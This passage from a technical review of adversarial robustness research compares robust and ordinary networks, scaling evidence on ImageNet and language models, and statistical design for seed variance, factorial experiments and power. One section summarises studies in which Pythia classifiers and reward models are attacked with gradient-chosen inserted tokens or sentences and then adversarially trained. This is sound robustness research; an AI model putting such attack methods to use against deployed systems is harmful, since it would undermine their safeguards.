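| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the apparent loss of accuracy from robustness shrinks by more than a third when the architectures match. A small part of that reduction, about 0.4 points, seems to come from excluding one very inaccurate network that had no match.

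Of the 184 networks with a match, 94 are matched only approximately, to a related architecture, because no score from ordinary training was available for their own. Some of these substitutes are poor. For a 70-layer network, Bunzel used the 95.34% score of a smaller 40-layer one, although an even shallower 28-layer network reaches 96.0%. The 70-layer network would probably do at least that well with ordinary training, so robust training probably reduces its accuracy by more than the comparison suggests.

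Bunzel overstates the matched comparison by describing it as isolating the effect of adversarial training. Matching removes one difference between the groups, but the ordinary scores still come from older published recipes, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 used additional data.

### ImageNet

The best ImageNet network in Bunzel's comparison has 62.12% AutoAttack accuracy at a radius of 4/255. Large modern architectures are also trained differently, so architecture alone may not explain scores like this. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes four robust ImageNet networks trained at the same radius. The oldest design, ResNet-101, had a shorter training schedule, while the three newer ones trained for 300 epochs with a different optimizer and stronger augmentation.

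Leaderboard entries also aren't independent. Of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench in February 2025, seven were either one of two large networks, a smaller version of one, or a model built on one. Counting these as seven independent data points makes a trend line look more certain than it should.

A fairer test of model size keeps the training recipe fixed. *MIMIR* (2023) lists two vision transformers from earlier work that had the same kind of pretraining and the same number of epochs and attack steps. The one with 22.1 million parameters reached 44.04% AutoAttack accuracy. The other, with about four times as many parameters (86.6 million), reached 50.30%, which is 6.3 points higher.

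The training recipe can matter much more than that. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), a transformer of the larger size reached 28.81% after only 10 epochs of training. Two changes to the training method raised this to 34.62%, still almost 16 points below the 50.30% in the comparison above. The same changes added only 0.7 points for a different transformer, so how much a method helps also depends on the architecture.

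Bartoldson and colleagues left open whether their formula holds for transformers or for ImageNet, and testing it would take a lot of compute. *Generalist++* (2025) cut the number of attack steps from ten to three in its ImageNet experiments to save compute.

Almost all the evidence at this scale concerns attacks rather than proofs because, as Brau and colleagues note, exact verification takes more computation as the number of neurons grows. Lipschitz networks such as LipNeXt are the main exception.

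### Language models

Families of language models that differ mainly in size make it easier to isolate the effect of size. Pythia is especially useful because all its models were trained on the same text in the same order. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into text classifiers. They attacked each input by adding ten tokens (pieces of text) chosen using the model's gradients, and repeated most tests with at least three seeds.

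Without adversarial training, the effect of model size depended on the task. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the models compared the lengths of two words. Results were also mixed for a second model family, Qwen2.5.

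Adversarial training worked at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same robustness, but they used more compute overall because each example took more compute to process.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed these Pythia results under a preregistered plan. The adversarial training compute needed to push attack success below 10% grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times as large needs about four times as much. Compute for the original training grows tenfold, so adversarial training takes up a smaller share of the total as models grow. Canale cautions that the recipe varied with model size, which could affect the exponent.

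Howe and colleagues found that doubling compute for both attacker and defender helped the attacker more at every model size they tested. This advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers suggest it might eventually disappear, but that would require the trend to continue well beyond their data.

Other results also suggest that model size alone doesn't reliably predict robustness. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three reward models, which score the quality of text, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and one attack, which inserts sentences into the text, worked better on larger models. The models came from the same series but started from different releases of Llama, so size wasn't the only difference between them.

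The strongest argument that model size explains robustness is theoretical. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studied simplified linear models of how a language model learns from examples in its prompt. In these models, for the same loss of ordinary performance, extra capacity reduced the harm from attacks more than strong regularization, data augmentation or adversarial training did. Howe and colleagues' spam results show that real models don't always follow this pattern.

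### Which comparisons identify a cause

A comparison can isolate the effect of data, model size or compute only if nothing else that affects robustness changes at the same time. The table shows whether each of the main comparisons meets this condition.

| Comparison | Factor of interest | What else changed | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, network sizes | Model size | Compute | A cause, for one convolutional design |
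| Bartoldson and colleagues, diffusion steps | Image quality | Little | A cause, on CIFAR-10 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, dataset sizes | Amount of data | Training length, learning rate, batch size | A joint effect of data and longer training |
| Howe and colleagues, Pythia without adversarial training | Model size | Compute | A cause, but one that varies by task |
| Zimmerli and colleagues, 36 models | Data and model size | Architecture, method, data quality | An association |
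| Bunzel, matched architectures | Adversarial training | Data, recipe, some architectures | An association with one difference reduced |

The amount of data is the hardest factor to isolate, even in the controlled experiment. Bartoldson and colleagues showed each generated image to a network about once, so a network with 100 million images also trained 20 times as long as one with 5 million. Their formula therefore doesn't separate the benefit of new images from the benefit of more training.

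Two earlier experiments held the amount of training fixed and got different results. Prach and Lampert's networks still improved with more real images when total computation was the same, while Altstidl and colleagues' networks gained almost nothing from having more than a million generated images. These results suggest that new real images help in themselves, but that much of the benefit of going from millions to hundreds of millions of generated images could come from training longer without repeating images. Both experiments used Lipschitz networks, so adversarial training may behave differently.

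## Experiments that separate data, settings and seeds

Public models differ in too many ways for researchers to tell what made one more robust. Researchers who train their own networks can choose what differs between them. This takes many training runs, so it helps to plan the comparison first.

### Writing a score as a sum

Suppose a researcher wants to know how generated images and stronger weight decay affect robust accuracy. The score of any one trained network is then a sum of six parts:

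score = baseline + data effect + settings effect + interaction + seed effect + test-set error

The baseline is the average score without generated images or stronger weight decay. The data effect is the change in that average from adding generated images alone, and the settings effect is the change from strengthening weight decay alone. The interaction is the extra gain or loss from combining the two, beyond the sum of their separate effects. The seed effect is the difference between one run's score and the average for its configuration. Test-set error arises because the test images are only a sample of those the network could face.

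The table gives made-up averages over many seeds.

| | Weaker weight decay | Stronger weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 50% | 54% |
| With generated images | 58% | 59% |

Many papers run an ablation, which removes one component at a time from the full recipe. Here, removing the generated images costs 5 points and weakening the weight decay costs 1 point, which suggests that the two changes are worth 6 points together. But the full recipe is 9 points above the baseline. Adding one component at a time to the baseline gives gains of 8 and 4 points, which suggests 12. The two methods disagree because each leaves out one of the four cells. With all four, the interaction is

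59 − 58 − 54 + 50 = −3 points

An interaction like this could arise if both changes reduce overfitting, so that their benefits partly overlap. Interactions can also reverse an effect, as when augmentation made the TASER penalty harmful instead of helpful.

A full factorial design covers every combination and also uses runs efficiently. With 24 runs, a one-at-a-time design has three cells of eight, so it estimates the data effect by comparing 8 runs with 8. The factorial design has four cells of six, so it can average over weight decay and compare 12 runs with 12.

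Detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size, because its standard error is twice as large. With n runs per cell and a seed standard deviation of s, the standard error is s/√n for an average effect and 2s/√n for an interaction. Each additional two-level factor doubles the number of cells, so five factors need 32 cells. A carefully chosen half of them is enough if interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

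Single runs can easily suggest an interaction between settings that doesn't exist. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) studied classifiers that examine an image through a series of crops. They tested two additions, close-ups of each crop's centre and blurring of its edges, in all four combinations. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of objects, blurring raised clean accuracy by 0.10 points without close-ups and lowered it by 0.77 points with them. When they retrained the two networks with close-ups using three seeds each, the one with blurring was 0.10 points more accurate on average. The retraining used one processor instead of three, but chance is the most likely explanation for the original difference.

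### What to hold fixed

An experiment that adds data should keep the amount of training the same, as Prach and Lampert's did. Adding a million generated images to CIFAR-10 without changing the number of epochs multiplies the amount of training by 21. Because larger datasets often need longer training, the researcher can also test several training lengths, or choose a length for each configuration from the same set of options.

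Li and colleagues' results show how much training length can matter. On a dataset of car photographs, their full method beat the baseline by 2.0 points of clean accuracy, but it had also received an extra stage of training. After both networks trained for another 30 epochs on the same schedule, the lead fell to 0.8 points. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, its lead of 0.7 points became a deficit of 1.3.

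Each arm also needs the same tuning budget, with settings chosen on validation images. The search still adds noise. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) ran each of three search methods 20 times, with up to 200 trials per run. The choice of settings caused about as much variance in the final score as the initial weights did.

Researchers usually tune the training settings once and then train several seeds with the chosen settings. Any luck in the search affects all of those runs, so averaging them helps less than averaging independent runs, just as correlation limits the benefit of an ensemble in randomized smoothing. With an average correlation of 0.1 between runs, ten runs are as informative as about five independent ones, and no number of runs can be more informative than ten independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues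 found that runs varying only the initial weights were never more informative than about two fully independent repeats. Runs varying every source of randomness except the search were equivalent to between 2 and 100 independent repeats, depending on the task. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the search every time.

The rule for choosing a checkpoint (the saved weights to test) can change which network ranks first. In Li and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, one of the crop-based networks beat its baseline by 0.17 points when each network was tested at its best epoch, but trailed by 0.38 points at the final epoch. The rule matters even more in adversarial training, where robust overfitting can lower robust accuracy by 8 points by the end of training. Researchers should use validation images, not test images, to choose the checkpoint.

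Every arm of the experiment needs the same attack, with the same number of steps and restarts. For certified accuracy, the verifier, timeout and hardware should also be the same, since a faster machine can finish more proofs before the timeout. Le and Cao chose a five-minute timeout because α,β-CROWN solved few additional problems after that in the 2025 verification contest. They used a quarter of a newer processor to roughly match the speed of the contest's processor.

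### The scale of the radius

The radius must also refer to the same pixel scale in every arm. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) faced this problem in *Defense That Attacks*, which compared 36 architectures using radii measured in brightness levels from 0 to 255. Some networks rescale pixel values internally, but the standard version of MobileNet expects values already scaled to between −1 and 1.

That conversion maps 255 levels onto a range of 2, so one unit on the new scale is about 128 levels. An attack with a radius of 1 on the converted image can therefore change each value by half its full range instead of by one level. MobileNet would look far less robust than a network that converts its inputs internally. Awad and colleagues solved this by adding a conversion layer to every network that lacked one, so every attack changed the original pixels.

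This error is easy to spot because its effect is large. A radius of 8/255 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1 is harder to notice, because it allows changes of only 4 pixel levels and makes a network look more robust than it is. One check is to convert the attacked images back to ordinary pixel values and measure the largest change.

### Separating the sources of randomness

Bouthillier and colleagues gave each random choice in training its own seed so they could measure its effect separately. On five tasks, they changed each seed 200 times while keeping the others fixed. They did another 200 runs with every seed fixed to measure numerical noise from the software and hardware.

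Bouthillier and colleagues found that the choice of data caused the most variance. They measured this by drawing new training sets at random and testing on the images left out of each draw. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the training data. Robustness studies nearly always use the standard CIFAR-10 split, so their standard deviations don't include the variance from the choice of data.

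A simple formula predicted the variation from the choice of data well. If a network is right with probability p on each of n test images, the standard deviation of its score is

√( p(1 − p)/n )

At 50% robust accuracy, the standard error from sampling test images is 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 images and 5 points with 100. Part of this error cancels when two networks are compared on the same images.

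Newer work on image generators separates the sources of variation in more detail. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) trained the same generator repeatedly and measured how much its FID varied.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.44 |
| Random noise added during training | 0.34 |
| Initial weights | 0.29 |
| Data order | 0.22 |
| Nothing except hardware effects | 0.05 |

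If the three middle sources acted independently, their combined standard deviation would be 0.50, but the measured value was 0.44. The relative gap was larger in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which trained five small language models for each condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both changed, compared with the 0.0105 expected if the two sources were independent.

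This is probably because training magnifies small differences. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) describes an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent led to substantially different results. Once two runs differ, another source of randomness may add little further variation. Fixing one source therefore removes less variance than measuring that source alone would suggest.

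These studies disagree about how much hardware matters. Summers and Dinneen found that all sources of randomness, including hardware, had similar effects. In Dufour and colleagues' runs, hardware barely changed FID, even though the final weights typically differed by 5% to 6%. Neither result concerns robustness, so a robustness study should measure hardware effects by repeating a few runs with every seed fixed.

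The seed sometimes controls less than the researcher expects. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), it changed the initial weights but not the data order, so all three runs in each group trained on the same batches in the same order. The paper discloses this and describes its standard deviations as lower bounds. The language-model result suggests that they may be only slightly too low.

The sources can also interact. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports a standard deviation across three data splits of 0.012 when training used a random order and 0.031 when the order was fixed. With only three splits, that difference could be due to chance.

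Generated data adds further randomness through the generator's seeds. In Dufour and colleagues' experiments, retraining the generator changed FID about three times as much as drawing new images from the same generator. An experiment that uses a single generator doesn't show whether its result would hold for another generator trained in the same way.

### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends on the seed standard deviation s and the smallest difference worth detecting, δ. Rearranging a standard formula given by Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, the number of runs per arm is

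n ≈ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (s/δ)² ≈ 15.7 · (s/δ)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ (80% power). With s = 0.3 points, a value typical of certified training on CIFAR-10, detecting a difference of 0.5 points takes 6 runs per arm. With s = 5.9 points, as in one of Le and Cao's Mars frost tests, detecting even a 2-point difference takes 137 runs per arm.

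The formula gives too few runs when samples are small because it treats s as known. In the first example, a t-test, which allows for the uncertainty in s, has about 74% power with 6 runs per arm and needs 7 to reach 80%. A poor guess at s matters more. If the true value were 0.45 instead of 0.3, the formula would give 13 runs per arm.

Bouthillier and colleagues suggest comparing two methods by how often one beats the other when each trains a single network. They recommend calling a method better only if the evidence rules out chance and is compatible with a win rate above 75%. If scores are normally distributed, a 75% win rate corresponds to a lead of about one standard deviation across seeds. Their formula gives 29 runs per method, partly because they aim for 95% statistical power.

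They also simulated the usual practice of comparing one run of each method, counting a win only when the lead was at least as large as a typical published improvement. With this rule, they picked a winner about 10% of the time when the methods were equally good, and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements.

### When sharing seeds helps

A researcher can give both arms the same set of seeds and compare them seed by seed. If a seed that helps one arm also tends to help the other, part of the luck cancels. When both arms have the same standard deviation and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the number of pairs needed is

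n ≈ 15.7 · (1 − ρ) · (s/δ)²

With runs paired by seed, the example above needs 69 pairs instead of 137 runs per arm if the correlation between paired results is 0.5, and 14 pairs if it is 0.9. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 in an economic simulation with 22 shared seeds. The 95% interval for a policy's effect on one measure of inequality was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it. Sharma suggests that each seed led to the same kind of tax system with or without the policy.

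Reusing a seed may not give two training runs the same luck. The same seed gives unrelated initial weights in two different architectures. It also gives a different data order when the training set grows from 50,000 to 1,050,000 images. Adding an augmentation can use extra random numbers and change every later random choice, unless each source of randomness has its own seed. Even when two runs start identically, training can magnify a small difference in settings until their scores are unrelated.

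The standard deviations that Li and colleagues report allow an estimate of these correlations. On a dataset of bird photographs, the correlation between the baseline and the full method was about 0.99. On ImageNet-R, the correlation between the full method and a simpler version was about −0.8, so pairing made the comparison less precise. Each estimate comes from three seeds, far too few to measure a correlation, so neither is a sound basis for planning another study.

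Sharing seeds requires no extra training, but analysing the runs as pairs leaves less information for estimating the noise, since six pairs give only six differences, compared with 12 separate runs. If the correlation between paired runs is zero, the paired test is therefore slightly weaker. A safe approach is to plan the experiment assuming no correlation and treat any benefit from pairing as extra.

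### The cost of choosing the best run

Reporting only the best run makes luck look like an improvement. The table shows how large this effect is on average if scores follow a bell curve.

| Runs to choose from | Best run above the mean, in standard deviations | In points, if s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |

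If two methods are equally good, the best of ten runs of one will beat a single run of the other 10 times out of 11. Similarly, if all 100 configurations in a search were equally good, the winner would still appear to be 0.75 points better than average. Retraining the chosen configuration with new seeds and reporting the average result of those runs corrects this.

Le and Cao object to choosing the best seed after verification because this treats the seed as another setting to tune. The objection is right for comparisons between methods but weaker for someone deploying one network, because a certificate applies to that network however its owner chose it. However, the chosen network would keep only about 30% of its lead on new images if scores were as weakly correlated as in one of the Mars frost tests.

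A seed that gives better results than others may also lose that advantage when a setting changes. Dufour and colleagues ranked 25 generators that differed only in their seeds, then tuned a sampling setting called guidance for each one. Eight generators moved at least five places in the ranking.

### Using training logs

Training logs might make a comparison more precise without extra runs. Huang tested this by training three architectures on three datasets, with 50 runs per combination. The study measured clean accuracy, whose standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 points.

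The method uses a number recorded early in training, such as the validation loss a third of the way through, to explain part of a run's luck. The adjusted score is

final score − θ · (early loss − average early loss)

θ describes how strongly the early loss predicts the final score. If their correlation is r, the adjustment removes a share r² of the variance at best. Huang estimated θ separately for each architecture, because one architecture may have a higher early loss for reasons unrelated to luck, and a shared adjustment could remove part of the real difference. The adjustment changes only the uncertainty, so the reported difference between architectures stays the same.

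With 50 runs per arm, the adjustment narrowed the confidence interval in eight of nine comparisons, by 1.9% to 8.8%. The largest reduction is equivalent to adding about 20% more runs. With 10 runs per arm, the interval became wider in all nine comparisons, because estimating θ added more noise than the adjustment removed.

Choosing the predictor from the logs that had the strongest correlation increased the variance in six of nine combinations. Each combination had between 672 and 1,719 candidates, and some looked useful only by chance. The method worked well for one architecture, ConvNeXt-Tiny, where it reduced the variance by up to 34%.

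Robustness studies rarely have more than ten runs per arm, so this method would probably not help them. It also requires testing the final weights. If validation results determine which checkpoint to test, they are already part of the outcome, and Huang advises against adjusting for them.

### A complete plan

The following plan tests how generated images and weight decay affect robust and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, and how much the results vary across seeds. It has two levels of each factor:

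- real images only, or real images plus a million generated ones;
- a weight decay of 0.0002 or 0.0005.

It runs all four combinations with two training methods, TRADES and plain IBP, for a total of eight cells. Plain IBP is enough because newer certified methods have little or no advantage in certified accuracy at the chosen ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Both methods use the same seven-layer network, so architecture can't explain any difference in how they respond.

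Before training, the researcher sets aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation. The generator must not train on these images either, or tuning would favour the cells with generated data. The plan uses two generators, trained with different seeds.

In each cell, the researcher runs two independent searches of 10 trials each to choose the learning rate and one loss weight (β for TRADES and κ for IBP). In the cells with generated data, each search uses a different generator. The researcher then trains three new networks with the settings from each search. Every run has the same batch size and number of weight updates, and the researcher uses validation images to choose which checkpoint to test. The researcher also makes three exact repeats of one run for each method to measure how much variation comes from the hardware.

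| Stage | Calculation | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 8 cells × 2 searches × 10 trials | 160 |
| Final networks | 8 cells × 2 searches × 3 seeds | 48 |
| Exact repeats | 2 methods × 3 repeats | 6 |
| Total | | 214 |

The two generators require additional compute. Most of the compute goes to tuning, but without it, a cell could perform badly just because its learning rate suited a different cell.

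The researcher runs AutoAttack on each final network, using all 10,000 test images, but runs α,β-CROWN only on the IBP networks, since it can prove almost nothing about adversarially trained networks at this radius. α,β-CROWN gets five minutes per image, always on the same hardware, and the researcher counts proofs, successful attacks and timeouts separately. Certifying 2,000 images instead of 10,000 would save time but make each score noisier, and could triple the number of networks needed.

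With six networks per cell, the plan has about 80% power to detect effects of the following sizes.

| Score | Assumed seed standard deviation | Average effect of data or weight decay | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack accuracy, TRADES | 0.2 points | 0.25 points | 0.5 points |
| Certified accuracy, IBP | 0.4 points | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |

These figures assume that the two searches in a cell lead to similar results. If the searches differ by more than the seeds can explain, the researcher should analyse the average for each search instead of the individual networks, though this reduces statistical power. Testing several effects also raises the chance of a false positive, so the researcher should name the most important effect for each score in advance. Clean accuracy should be reported alongside both scores.

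The assumed standard deviations are the weakest part of the plan, since they come from other networks and settings. The researcher can check them halfway through, after training the 24 final networks from the first search in each cell. Looking only at the spread within cells, not at the differences between them, avoids biasing the result. If the standard deviation for certified accuracy were 0.6 points instead of 0.4, detecting an interaction of 1 point would take 12 IBP networks per cell, which means 24 more training runs.
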